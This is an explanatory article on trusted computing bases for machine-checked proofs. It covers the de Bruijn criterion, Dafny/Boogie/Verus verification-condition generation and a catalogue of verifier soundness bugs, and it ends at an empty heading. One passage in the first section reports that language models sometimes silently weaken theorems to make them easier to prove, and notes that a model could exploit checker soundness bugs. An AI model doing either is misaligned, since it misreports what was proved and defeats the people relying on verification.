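# Trusted computing base size as a criterion for trusting model-generated proofs

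## What it means to trust a machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written in a formal language, explicit enough for a computer program to check every step. Mathematicians use such proofs for theorems whose arguments are too long for referees to check by hand. Software engineers use them to show that a program, such as a compiler, does what its designers intended. In both cases people believe the result because a piece of software accepted the proof, so they have no more reason to trust the result than to trust the software. Computer scientists call that software, along with everything else that has to be right for an accepted proof to mean what it says, the trusted computing base, or trusted base for short. They generally prefer a small one, because people can inspect a small program more thoroughly than a large one. Language models now write long formal proofs,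 which makes it more pressing to decide how much weight that preference deserves.

Verifying a program takes a specification, a proof, and a checker. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must do. The proof is an argument that the program does it. The checker reads the specification, the program, and the proof, and outputs yes or no.

Take a method that returns the larger of two integers. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, it looks like this:

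```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. It requires the result m to be at least as large as both a and b. The proof has two cases. If a ≥ b, the method returns a, which is at least as large as both. Otherwise, the method returns b, which is larger than a. Dafny finds this proof automatically. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author states the claim as a theorem about all integers a and b, then either writes out the case split or calls a procedure that finds it.

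This specification is weaker than it looks. A method that returned |a| + |b| would also meet it, because that sum is never smaller than a or b. The specification would need another clause, requiring m to equal one of the two inputs, to rule that method out. A checker cannot detect the omission, because nothing in the formal text is wrong.

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, separated two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the text is a derivation in the given logic, and a machine can answer it. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Only a person can answer this, because the intended meaning is informal. To do so, the person must read the statement, any assumptions left unproved, and the definitions on which the statement depends, directly or through other definitions, but need not read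 the proof.

### Soundness, completeness and the cost of each kind of error

A checker is sound if it accepts only statements that follow from the axioms and rules of its logic, and complete if it accepts every statement that does follow. Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* points out that no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, but a program can mechanically decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement. So a program that only checks finished proofs can be sound, complete and short. A program that has to find the proofs will always miss some, and its developers will keep adding methods to find a few more. For this reason, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) called theorem provers "large and ugly" in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*.

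A soundness bug lets a checker accept a statement that does not follow from the checker's logic. The worst kind lets it accept a proof of False, a contradiction from which every statement follows. The checker can then be made to accept any statement, including the claim that a version of `Max` which always returns 0 meets its specification. A bad axiom has the same effect even if the checker's code has no bugs, so the axioms belong to the trusted base. In an example from Appel and colleagues, written in their checker's notation, one line declares a constant called `invalid` to be a proof of any formula, and the next line uses it to prove false.

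Some soundness bugs are milder. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, the documentation of a teaching tool for formal arithmetic, describes a 2026 audit of a sibling tool that had wrongly reported "QED" for Peirce's law. That law holds in classical logic but has no proof in constructive logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Soundness therefore depends on the rules in force, and a checker can be unsound because it accepts a statement that most mathematicians would call true. The error required four separate defects, all of them possible because the tool accepted its proof-search layer's report of success without rechecking the finished proof.

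The two ways of being wrong have very different costs. Suppose a checker rejects the correct `Max`. Its author sees the rejection and can rephrase the code, add an intermediate lemma or switch tools. The loss is an afternoon, perhaps. If the checker instead accepts a `Max` that returns the smaller number, its output looks just like the output for a correct program, and nobody has a reason to look further. The lost thing is the inference from "accepted" to "correct", and that inference was the whole point of the exercise. (Most proofs that a buggy checker has accepted are probably still fine. The trouble is that its verdict no longer tells anyone which.)

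The same asymmetry appears in access control. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes a system designed to be "fail-secure", meaning that a failure in an untrusted part may cause the system to wrongly deny access but never to wrongly grant it.

Still, the effort a proof requires matters. The proof of seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq. When proofs take that much work, most programs are never verified, and an unverified program has no guarantee that a soundness bug could invalidate. A tool that finds proofs automatically can therefore be worth some added risk. The main disagreement between the two families of tools described below is over how much risk is acceptable.

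### Where the term comes from

The term "trusted computing base" comes from computer security. Nibaldi (1979), in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, a MITRE Corporation report for the US Department of Defense, defined it as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". Every attempt to read or change data had to pass through these mechanisms, which also had to protect themselves from tampering and be verifiable. Because the base contained everything relevant to security, proving it correct would cover the security policy of the whole system, regardless of how the rest behaved. Designers should therefore keep the base simple and leave out any operation that security did not require.

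That reasoning holds only if the boundary is in the right place, and Rushby (1981) showed in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* how easily it can be misplaced. Designers put their security rules in a small kernel, then found that ordinary services could not work under those rules. A printer spooler running at the highest security classification could read everyone's files but was forbidden to delete the less secret ones after printing, so the designers made it a "trusted process" with permission to break the rule. Once such exceptions exist, verifying the kernel alone is not enough to show that the system is secure, and the kernel and all the trusted processes have to be verified together. Similarly, the line count of a proof checker's kernel means little if some other component can get a theorem accepted without the kernel.

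Lampson and colleagues brought the idea of a trusted computing base close to its present use. Finding the evidence to justify an access decision may require searching databases and distant servers, but a very simple algorithm can then check that the evidence is sufficient. Only that algorithm and the encryption it relies on have to be trusted. A proof checker can fairly be described the same way, with a proof in place of the evidence.

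The term "trusted computing base" moved into proof checking through proof-carrying code, a scheme in which the supplier of a machine-language program includes a proof that the program is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The recipient does not trust the supplier, so what remains to be trusted can be listed and measured. *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* puts the trusted code in one such system at about 26,000 lines. The proof checker made up only 1,400 of those lines, while the verification-condition generator, which turns code into a logical formula to be proved, made up about 23,000. Appel (2001) points out in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that a bug in the generator means that the supplier proves, and the recipient checks, the wrong formula.

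Appel's group removed the generator by defining the machine's instructions directly in the logic, which brought the trusted base under 2,700 lines. For comparison, they cite measurements of 50,000 to 200,000 lines for various Java virtual machines, which also check whether foreign code is safe. They admit that counting lines is crude but think it is better than no measure. In their own trusted base, 1,865 lines were specification, most of them describing what each instruction of the Sparc processor does. Most of the trusted base was therefore the statement of the theorem, which a better checker could not have shortened.

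### The de Bruijn criterion

In proof checking, the preference for small trusted bases is called the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who created the early proof language Automath in the 1960s. Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a system meets the criterion if it allows "independent checking by a small program". Many programs are faulty, so one may well doubt a computer's result when it checks a proof. De Bruijn's answer, as Barendregt and Wiedijk report it, was that a proof can run to megabytes while the program that checks it stays small, because the program only has to check that each step obeys one of a few logical rules. A logician can read such a program, and anyone who distrusts it can write another.

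Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, presents a small checker as the way out of a regress. Complex products need tools to verify them, those tools need verifying in turn, and the chain can stop only at a tool simple enough for people to judge directly. The criterion doesn't specify how simple that is. Peano Lab's checker has 234 lines, though it handles only elementary arithmetic. The prover NQTHM is at the other extreme. Pollack recalls a remark by J Moore, one of its creators, that until one especially long proof came along, NQTHM's code was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a person who wanted to believe those proofs would have done better to read them than to read the code.

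### Two designs

Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust, are designed to spare the programmer from writing proofs. The programmer writes the code and its specification, adding hints where needed, and the tool's front end translates them into verification conditions, which are logical formulas whose truth implies that the program meets its specification. The front end passes these to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas over arithmetic, arrays and similar theories can be satisfied. For `Max`, this process takes no effort from the user. In ordinary use the solver returns only a verdict, so there is no proof for a second program to check, and both the translation and the solver belong to the trusted base.

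Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light send every proof through a kernel, the only component that can accept something as a theorem. Search procedures of any size can run outside the kernel, which rejects any invalid proofs they produce. Lean and Rocq build a complete proof as data, which a separate checker can examine again. Isabelle and HOL Light descend from LCF, which Robin Milner developed in the 1970s, when a complete proof easily filled a computer's memory. LCF therefore kept theorems but discarded their proofs, and used the programming language's type system to ensure that only the kernel's inference rules could produce a theorem. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, insists that this design is an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion, because even a small kernel leaves no certificate for a sceptic to check, so the sceptic has to trust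 the kernel.

### What both designs take for granted

Whichever tool accepts `Max`, its user also relies on the following.

- The specification has to express what people want, and so do all the definitions it uses. If a library defined `>=` wrongly, the proof about `Max` would be a proof about something else.
- The axioms of the logic have to be consistent.
- The text on the screen has to match the formula inside the checker. Pollack complains that discussions of LCF-style provers often overlook this, and treat the kernel as the only critical part.
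- One compiler produced the running checker from its source code, and another turns `Max` into machine instructions. A fault in the second can make the finished program return the smaller number although its proof is perfectly good.
- The operating system has to give the checker the same file that people later compile and run.
- The hardware has to compute correctly. In 1994 users of Intel's Pentium processor discovered that it got certain divisions wrong.

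A bug in a proof checker's own code is more worrying than one in the compiler, operating system or hardware beneath it. Pollack argues that these underlying components are largely interchangeable, so one can rerun the check on a different platform, and that it would be "incredible" for independent platforms to make the same mistake. Changing platforms does not remove a bug in the checker's own code.

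Rerunning a proof check gives no further reason to trust the specification. Paulson considers the specification the most important concern, especially when it models something in the real world, and says that researchers have often formalised security protocols in dubious ways that favour the result they want. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook recalls verified collision-avoidance software whose guarantee covered objects flying at exactly constant velocity and the same altitude, and remarks that nobody would need the software if everything flew that way.

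Most of this thinking assumed an author who wanted the theorem to be true. Paulson does imagine a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it by tampering with how formulas appear on screen, but thinks designing against such people seems paranoid. A language model is neither an honest colleague nor a crook. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, the CertiRocq developer describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line compiler proof in about four days, often unattended, by submitting text to the checker, reading the errors and trying again. Comparable work by hand had taken several months. The essay argues that people need to trust only the specification and the checker, not the model, but warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Cook is fairly relaxed about the checker, because a wrong result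 would get through only if the model's faulty proof happened to exploit an unknown bug in the prover, and Cook considers it far more likely that someone is proving the wrong thing. That argument is good for accidental errors but weaker for an author that keeps revising until the checker accepts the proof, because exploiting a soundness bug would end that process just as a valid proof would.

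## How verification conditions and an SMT solver certify a program

Three programs determine whether Dafny accepts `Max`. Dafny itself translates the method into Boogie, a simpler language that several verification tools share. The Boogie tool turns the translation into a logical formula. The SMT solver Z3 then checks whether any values of the variables make that formula false. A mistake in any of the three programs can cause Dafny to accept an incorrect method.

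### From Dafny to Boogie

Boogie has only a few basic commands. `assert A` makes an execution fail if A is false. `assume A` discards every execution in which A is false, so that it counts neither for nor against the program. `havoc x` gives x an arbitrary value, and a `goto` with several labels may continue at any of them. Fedchin, Dean and colleagues, in *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny*, print a function from an Amazon encryption library next to its Boogie translation, where each branch is a free choice between blocks that begin with opposite `assume` commands. Without the bookkeeping, `Max` comes out like this:

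```
Entry: goto Then, Else;
Then:  assume a >= b;  m := a;  goto Exit;
Else:  assume a < b;   m := b;  goto Exit;
Exit:  assert m >= a && m >= b;
```

The `ensures` line has become an assertion at the end, and the method is correct if no execution violates it. An execution may go to `Then` when a < b, but the `assume` discards that execution.

According to *A Tutorial on Using Dafny to Construct Verified Software* (2017), this translation also defines what a Dafny program means. This makes the translator hard to check, because its output is itself the definition it would be checked against. The translation can still differ from what programmers expect or from what the compiled program does. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) gives a separate definition for a subset of the language.

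### Weakest preconditions

Boogie then turns the commands into logic by working backwards from the end of the program, using a method that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1975. The weakest precondition of a statement S for a condition Q, written wp(S, Q), is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees that no assertion in S fails and that Q is true if S finishes. Whether S finishes needs a separate check. The basic rules use ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not", and A ⇒ B for "if A then B", which is true whenever A is false.

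| Statement S | wp(S, Q) |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | Q with e in place of x |
| `S1; S2` | wp(S1, wp(S2, Q)) |
| `if c {S1} else {S2}` | (c ⇒ wp(S1, Q)) ∧ (¬c ⇒ wp(S2, Q)) |
| `assert A` | A ∧ Q |
| `assume A` | A ⇒ Q |
| `havoc x` | Q for every value of x |

The rules for `assert` and `assume` differ by one connective, and much of the risk in this design comes from that difference. To establish Q after `assert P`, the verifier must prove P ∧ Q, but after `assume P` it only has to prove P ⇒ Q. `assume false` therefore removes every proof obligation that follows it, because "false ⇒ Q" is true for every Q. Programmers can also write `assume` in their own Dafny code, so anyone who audits a proof has to look for it.

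The assignment rule causes practical problems. Nezamabadi and colleagues point out that substitution is easy to get wrong when several variables change at once, and that it can make formulas grow very large. If b is assigned a + a and x is then assigned b + b + b, substitution turns x < y into a formula with six copies of a. They instead keep the assignment in the formula as a local definition. Boogie gives each assignment a fresh copy of the variable, so that `m := a` becomes `assume m1 == a`. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)* (Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers, 2021) describes this method in detail.

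This trick is safe only if no copy receives two values. Suppose a bug made Boogie reuse `m1` for a later assignment. The commands `assume m1 == a` and `assume m1 == a + 1` would together discard every execution, and every assertion after them would pass.

### The verification condition of `Max`

For `Max`, the condition Q that has to hold at the end is m ≥ a ∧ m ≥ b. The assignment rule gives one result for each branch:

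```
wp(m := a, Q)  =  a ≥ a ∧ a ≥ b
wp(m := b, Q)  =  b ≥ a ∧ b ≥ b
```

The rule for conditionals joins them:

```
(a ≥ b ⇒ a ≥ a ∧ a ≥ b)  ∧  (a < b ⇒ b ≥ a ∧ b ≥ b)
```

*MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) gives the general form of a verification condition as "precondition ⇒ wp(body, postcondition)". `Max` has no precondition, so the joined formula is the whole verification condition. If it is true for all integers a and b, the method meets its specification.

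An SMT solver searches for values that satisfy a formula, which is the wrong way round for proving that a formula always holds. The verifier therefore negates the verification condition and sends this to Z3:

```
(a ≥ b ∧ ¬(a ≥ a ∧ a ≥ b))  ∨  (a < b ∧ ¬(b ≥ a ∧ b ≥ b))
```

Here ∨ means "or". Since a ≥ a is always true, the left half can hold only if both a ≥ b and a < b. The right half likewise needs both a < b and b < a. No integers satisfy either half, so Z3 returns "unsatisfiable". The original formula is therefore true for every a and b, so one query covers infinitely many inputs.

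Swapping the two assignments makes the method return the smaller number. The negation then has a solution, such as a = 1 and b = 0, and Dafny reports that the postcondition might not hold. Anyone can confirm this solution by running the method on 1 and 0. Dafny accepts a program only when the solver answers "unsatisfiable", and that answer gives users nothing similar to check unless the verifier obtains a proof from the solver and checks it.

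### Loops

The number of times a loop will run may depend on the input, so the verifier cannot simply unroll it. The programmer supplies an invariant, a condition I that holds before the loop and after each pass through it. For a loop with guard c and body B, the weakest precondition for Q is:

```
I  ∧  for all values of the variables that B assigns:
        (I ∧ c  ⇒ wp(B, I))
      ∧ (I ∧ ¬c ⇒ Q)
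```

The loop invariant must hold when the loop starts, one pass through the loop body from any state that satisfies the invariant must preserve it, and the invariant must imply the postcondition Q once the loop guard fails.

Nezamabadi and colleagues use a method that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. It starts with i = 1 and sum = 0, and while i ≤ n, it adds i to the sum and then increases i by one. The invariant is 1 ≤ i ≤ n + 1 and sum = (i − 1)i/2. This is true at the start, given n ≥ 0. Each pass changes the sum to (i − 1)i/2 + i, which equals i(i + 1)/2 and so matches the invariant for the new i. When the loop stops, i > n and i ≤ n + 1, so i = n + 1 and the sum is n(n + 1)/2.

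Boogie gets the same effect by replacing the loop with loop-free code. This code asserts the invariant on entry, havocs every variable that the body assigns (gives it an arbitrary value), and assumes the invariant. The resulting states cover the start of any iteration. The code then goes through the body once, asserts the invariant again and ends that path.

The list of assigned variables has to be complete. If Boogie left i off it, i would still equal 1 after the loop in the verification condition. The invariant would then give sum = 0, and the failed guard 1 ≤ n would leave n = 0 as the only case to consider. Without any error in Z3, all the assertions would pass and the verifier would accept the postcondition `sum == 0`, although the real method returns 55 for n = 10.

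Verifiers also routinely reject correct programs. Gauci (2018), in *Dafny*, gives a loop that hands out audio guides one at a time while there are fewer guides than people. Dafny rejects the assertion that the two numbers are equal after the loop, because the loop's exit condition guarantees only that there are at least as many guides as people. The code is correct, and adding the invariant that guides never outnumber people fixes the proof.

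### Method calls

A call has a similar rule. For `x := M(e)`, the caller must prove M's precondition for the argument e. It may then assume M's postcondition, and must prove Q for every result the postcondition allows. The rule does not use M's body, which keeps each formula small. *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)* (Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues, 2022) calls this modular verification.

It also exposes the weak specification of `Max`. Suppose another method contains these lines:

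```
var t := Max(3, 5);
assert t == 5;
```

Dafny rejects the assertion because the specification guarantees only that t ≥ 3 and t ≥ 5, which allows t = 6. The code does return 5, but Dafny cannot use that fact to verify the caller until someone adds the missing clause to the specification. If the caller had needed only t ≥ 5, it would have passed verification and the omission would not have shown up.

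When a method calls itself, its proof relies on the method's own postcondition, which would be circular without a check that the recursion ends. For this check, the programmer gives a quantity that must decrease at each call and cannot fall below zero. A standard test is John McCarthy's "91 function", which returns n − 10 for n above 100 and otherwise calls itself on n + 11, then calls itself again on the result. It returns 91 for all inputs up to 100. The decreasing quantity is 111 − n, so it decreases in the second call only if the first call returned something larger than n, and only the first call's postcondition shows that it did. Termination and correctness therefore depend on each other. Nezamabadi and colleagues justify this by induction, with each call relying on the specification only for calls with a smaller quantity.

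### Background axioms

`Max` needs only integer arithmetic, which is built into Z3. Programs with objects, sequences or lists need more, which the verifier supplies as axioms at the front of the formula. Parthasarathy and colleagues describe this structure for Boogie, where the verification condition is that the axioms imply the weakest precondition.

To reason about memory, a verifier can treat the heap as a single map from locations to values. After a write, reading that location gives the new value, and reading any other location gives its old value. In Dafny, a method's `modifies` clause lists what the method may change, so after a call the verifier keeps what it had established about everything else. The verifier represents sequences as values of an abstract type, with axioms such as "the length of two joined sequences is the sum of their lengths". Under the axioms for a list data type,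 an empty list never equals a non-empty one, and two equal non-empty lists have equal first elements and equal remainders.

Functions that the programmer defines bring axioms too. *The Dafny Integrated Development Environment* (2014) explains that each Dafny function becomes a Boogie function, plus a procedure that checks whether the definition makes sense. For the Fibonacci numbers the axiom is:

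```
for all n ≥ 0:  fib(n) = if n < 2 then n else fib(n−1) + fib(n−2)
```

Suppose the tool accepted a function with the definition f(n) = f(n) + 1. Its axiom would require some integer to equal itself plus one, which is impossible. The solver's query combines the axioms with the negated obligation. Since nothing can satisfy the axioms, "unsatisfiable" is the correct answer for every program, including the `Max` that returns the smaller number. *Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires every recursive function in a specification to terminate, and it restricts recursive types, which can also introduce non-termination.

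The encoding of types can introduce less obvious contradictions. Parthasarathy and colleagues noticed that Boogie's formulas require a function to return a value of its declared type even when its arguments have the wrong type. This is harmless if every type has at least one value, but a function returning a type with no values would make the axioms inconsistent. To rule this out, they used the proof assistant Isabelle to build a model of Boogie's type encoding, meaning an interpretation in which all the axioms are true together. Users remain responsible for the consistency of any axioms they declare in their own Boogie programs.

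### Triggers, timeouts and "unknown"

Most of these axioms begin with "for all", and no algorithm can decide every formula of that kind, so solvers use heuristics. Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2024) describe the main one in a later paper also called *Verus*. Each "for all" statement has a trigger, a pattern such as f(x). When the solver finds a matching expression such as f(3) during its search, it adds the statement's instance for x = 3.

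With a narrow trigger, the solver may never produce the instance that would finish the proof, while a broad trigger can make it produce too many useless ones. The Fibonacci axiom can keep triggering itself, because an instance for n mentions fib(n − 1), which matches the trigger again. Dafny and Verus therefore use a counter called fuel to limit how often the solver may unfold a recursive definition. By default, Dafny picks broad triggers, which suit small programs. Verus picks as few triggers as possible, so beginners have more work to do but large projects hit fewer timeouts.

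Triggers do not affect soundness. If a statement holds for all x, it holds for x = 3, so adding that instance cannot make a satisfiable query unsatisfiable. A bad trigger can only keep the solver from finding a contradiction. Z3 then returns "unknown" or runs out of time, and the verifier reports a failure. As long as the verifier counts only "unsatisfiable" as success, a bad trigger cannot make it accept an incorrect program.

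Other faults also affect either precision or soundness. A missing axiom, a superfluous check or a wrong "satisfiable" from the solver makes the verifier reject correct programs, which Irfan and colleagues call a precision bug. A false axiom, a forgotten check, a stray `assume` or a wrong "unsatisfiable" makes the verifier unsound, so it can accept incorrect programs.

Triggers affect when a false axiom causes problems. The axiom for f above yields a contradiction only in queries where the solver instantiates it, which usually requires the program to mention f. The verifier would still reject ordinary incorrect programs. A false axiom can therefore go unnoticed until somebody writes an expression that triggers it, so a long record of correct rejections is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems.

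### How Verus differs

Verus applies the same method to Rust. For a `Max` over Rust's 64-bit unsigned integers, the formula is the one above with the added assumption that a and b lie between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1. Verus reaches Z3 through two intermediate languages, VIR and AIR, instead of Boogie. According to the code notes that come with Verus, the Rust compiler parses the program into its internal form, which Verus converts into VIR, then AIR, and finally queries for Z3. RustRepo's *Verified Rust for low-level systems code*, a copy of early project documentation, describes VIR as a simplified subset of Rust and AIR as a language of `assert` and `assume` statements. AIR has roughly the same role in Verus as Boogie has in Dafny.

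The larger difference is in how the two tools handle memory. The borrow checker in Rust's compiler ensures that while one reference can change a piece of data, no other reference can reach it. Lattuada and colleagues' 2023 paper illustrates the benefit with a function that moves money from one account to another. In Dafny, the two parameters might refer to the same account, so the proof fails until the programmer adds a precondition that they differ. In Rust, the borrow checker rejects any call that passes the same account twice, before the program reaches Z3. Verus can therefore represent a mutable reference as two values, one from before the call and one from after, and needs no model of the heap for ordinary code.

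That leaves fewer axioms to get wrong and smaller queries to solve, but it adds the borrow checker to the trusted base. If a bug in the borrow checker allowed the double call, the function's postconditions would imply that one balance had both risen and fallen by the same amount, and the solver might then prove any assertion from that contradiction.

Some Rust code has to bypass the borrow checker's rules, for example to build a doubly linked list. Verus provides trusted building blocks for this, with specifications that its developers wrote by hand. One reads a vector element without the usual bounds check, and its precondition requires the index to be in range. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Verus also relies on axioms for common library types such as `Vec` and `HashMap`.

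*VerusBelt* proves that a large part of Verus's type system is sound, but it does not cover the tool's code. It also works out how Verus could fully support mutable references. Directly adapting an earlier approach led to a paradox, because a program could look up the value that a reference would hold in the future and use it to store a different one. The researchers repaired the rules before Verus adopted them. Even a perfect implementation of the unrepaired rules would have been unsound, so the trusted base has to include the design as well as the code.

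### What has to be right

According to Lattuada et al. (2024), a Verus result depends on the top-level specifications, the verifier, the solvers and the Rust compiler. The list is longer if the verifier's parts are counted separately, and Verus, like every checker, also depends on the hardware and operating system.

| Part | Dafny | Verus |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Specifications and any assumptions | The same, plus hand-written specifications of trusted building blocks |
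| Source analysis | Dafny's parser and type checker | Rust's parser, type checker and borrow checker, plus Verus's own checks |
| Translation | Dafny to Boogie | Rust's internal form to VIR to AIR |
| Formula generation | Boogie | AIR to solver queries |
| Background axioms | Heap, collections, data types, functions | Integer ranges, data types, functions, library types |
| Solver | Z3 | Z3, plus specialised solvers where the user opts in |
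| Compilation | Dafny's compiler, then the compiler of the target language | Rust compiler |

The last row concerns the running program more than the proof. Dafny translates verified code into a language such as C# or Rust, and that language's compiler then compiles the result. *Baking for Dafny* (2025) counts both steps as trusted. Fedchin and colleagues add external libraries to the trusted components. Dafny cannot verify these libraries, and their specifications may be wrong.

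Parthasarathy and colleagues reported in 2021 that Boogie had over 30,000 lines of C#. That is more than the 26,000 trusted lines of the proof-carrying code system in the previous section, without counting Dafny's translator or a solver. Boogie's repository also had more than 5,000 commits, so a careful reading of the code would soon have been out of date. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026), a paper on verifying cryptographic hardware, mentions in passing, without giving a count, that the solvers Z3 and cvc5 have "hundreds of thousands of lines each".

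On those figures, the solver is by far the biggest item, but it is also the easiest to cross-check because different solvers accept the same input format. The hardware project had earlier run 363 queries through both Z3 and cvc5 and found no disagreement. A second solver gives some protection against a wrong "unsatisfiable" result, but not against a forgotten check or a false axiom, since both solvers would receive the same bad formula and could both answer it correctly.

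## Soundness bugs in Dafny, Boogie, Verus and the solvers beneath them

Dafny's developers marked eight bug fixes as soundness fixes between version 4.6.0, the current release in May 2024, and version 4.11.0 in August 2025. Dafny's *Releases* page and its older *Release Notes* describe each fix in about one line.

| Release | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| 4.6.0 (by May 2024) | No check that certain arguments of a "two-state" predicate existed in the earlier heap |
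| 4.7.0 (June 2024) | A fault involving `fresh` in a constructor's postcondition |
| 4.9.1 (December 2024) | An `{:only}` attribute in one file affected verification in others |
| 4.9.1 | The verifier assumed properties of a new object too early |
| 4.9.1 | Maps counted as comparable even if their values were not |
| 4.9.1 | Wrong handling of equality for some user-defined types |
| 4.11.0 (August 2025) | A fault involving `old` or `fresh` in the `ensures` clause of an opaque block |
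| 4.11.0 | A background axiom covered functions it should not have covered |

Five of the eight bugs concern the heap or objects on it. Verus needs no heap model for ordinary code, so it has fewer places where such bugs can occur. However, the paradox in its planned rules for mutable references came from the method it uses to avoid a heap model.

The count of eight is probably too low, because the developers do not label every fix that could affect soundness. Dafny's issue tracker does not provide a reliable count either, because its general bug label covers crashes, unsoundness and incorrect output together. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 653 issues under that label. *Compiler Fuzzing in Continuous Integration* (Boonriong, Zetzsche and Donaldson, 2025) gives a total of 2,727 issue reports, most of which have nothing to do with soundness or even with bugs in the compiler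 being tested.

### Missing checks

Dafny already had termination checks for ordinary recursion, and version 4.5.0 extended them to some kinds of trait implementation they had not covered. The developers did not label this change as a soundness fix. A trait is a list of functions that several types can each define in their own way. Suppose a type defines its version of F(n) as "call F(n) through the trait, then add one". The call leads back to the same definition, so F(n) = F(n) + 1, which is a less obvious form of the contradictory axiom from the previous section.

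The missing check in 4.6.0 concerned the arguments of two-state predicates. These predicates compare the heap at two moments, for example to state that an account's balance has not fallen since a method began. Their arguments must already exist at the earlier moment unless the programmer marks them as new, but Dafny did not check this. A caller could pass an account created between the two moments, and the verifier would treat it as if it had an earlier balance.

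Programmers put the `{:only}` attribute on a method to verify just that method while they work on it. Because of a bug, since fixed, the attribute also affected other files, so a forgotten `{:only}` could leave methods there unverified. This bug didn't require a faulty formula, because the solver never received formulas for the skipped methods.

### A false axiom

Dafny 4.11.0 restricted an axiom about allocation, meaning which objects exist in a given heap. The verifier now generates the axiom only for functions that read the heap. Anything a function finds by reading a heap exists in that heap. But a function that doesn't read the heap returns the same result for every heap, so the axiom could imply that an object exists in a heap from before its creation, which contradicts the fact that the object is new.

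Dafny 4.4.0 added an option that warns when a proof depends on contradictory assumptions, but the developers hid it at first because it sometimes raised false alarms on trivial proofs. Version 4.8.1 added a way to prove that parts of the background axioms are consistent.

### A wrong encoding

The clearest example of a wrong translation comes from outside the tools discussed so far. *Fix early return soundness in Laurel* (2026) is a proposed change to Laurel, a language used in the Strata verification project. Laurel's translator had encoded an early `return` as `assume false`, which discards the execution. This correctly skips the rest of the method's body, but it also skips the postcondition check that comes after it.

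Here is what the same mistake would do to a version of `Max` that returns early with the smaller number when a ≥ b:

```
Then:  assume a >= b;  m := b;  assume false;
Else:  assume a < b;   m := b;  goto Exit;
Exit:  assert m >= a && m >= b;
```

The first path never reaches the assertion, so its wrong result goes unchecked. The second path is correct, so the method passes verification. The proposed fix replaces `assume false` with a jump to the exit, which still skips the rest of the body but keeps the postcondition check.

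Dafny 4.9.1 removed a misplaced assumption about constructors. A constructor builds an object in two phases, and the object may not have all its promised properties until the first phase ends. The verifier had assumed those properties during the first phase, so it could use facts that were not yet true.

### An optimization of the formula

Verifiers also simplify or hide parts of a formula to make it easier to solve. Hiding facts is normally safe, because a solver given fewer facts can prove less. It becomes unsafe if the replacement for the hidden part implies more than the original did.

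Dafny 4.9.0 introduced opaque blocks in October 2024 to speed up verification. A programmer marks a block of code as opaque and gives it an `ensures` clause. The verifier proves the clause from the code inside, then uses only the clause when it checks the code after the block. In the clause, `old(x)` refers to the value of x at an earlier point, and `fresh(x)` states that x is an object created since then. The verifier must use the same earlier point when it proves the clause and when it later assumes it. Otherwise, it assumes a different statement from the one it proved. In August 2025, Dafny's developers fixed a soundness bug involving `old` and `fresh` in opaque blocks.

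### XDsmith and the search for verifier bugs

Most of these fixes came from ordinary development and bug reports. Irfan and colleagues instead searched for bugs with XDsmith, the first fuzzer for Dafny. A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of random inputs and checks for wrong behaviour. For a verifier, each input is an annotated program, and the check requires knowing in advance whether the verifier should accept it, which in general would take a second, perfect verifier.

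XDsmith avoids this problem by generating programs that have no loops, no recursion and no input. Each program has exactly one execution, so XDsmith can run it and record the value of every relevant variable. It then gives each method a precondition and a postcondition of the form "x equals this value" and adds assertions whose truth or falsity is known from that run. Dafny has a soundness bug if it accepts a program with a false assertion, and it may have a precision bug if it rejects a program whose assertions are all true.

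The team ran XDsmith for three months, at about 100,000 programs a day. They found 31 bugs, all of which Dafny's developers confirmed.

| How the team found the bug | Verifier soundness | Verifier precision | Compiler | Pretty-printer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the verifier | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Testing the compilers | 2 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| By hand | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 8 | 19 | 1 |
| Fixed at publication | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

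So only three of the 31 were soundness bugs in the verifier, and the part of XDsmith built to find them found none.

The two bugs that the team describes are fairly mild. In one, the verifier accepted `new array<int>`, which creates an array without giving its length. The compilers then produced malformed code, which the C# compiler rejected, so a programmer would have noticed. The team found the other while writing down Dafny's rules for XDsmith. A Dafny set may contain only values that can be tested for equality, which excludes functions. But a map may have functions as its values, and Dafny let programs ask for the set of those values without reporting an error. The map fix in Dafny 4.9.1, more than two years later, closed a related gap.

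The zero shows little because XDsmith's programs left out loops, recursion and changes to existing objects, and their annotations contained no "for all" statements. A verifier needs most of its termination checks, heap axioms and triggers to handle these features. Most of the soundness fixes since 2024 involve code that XDsmith could not have generated.

### Later testing of verifiers

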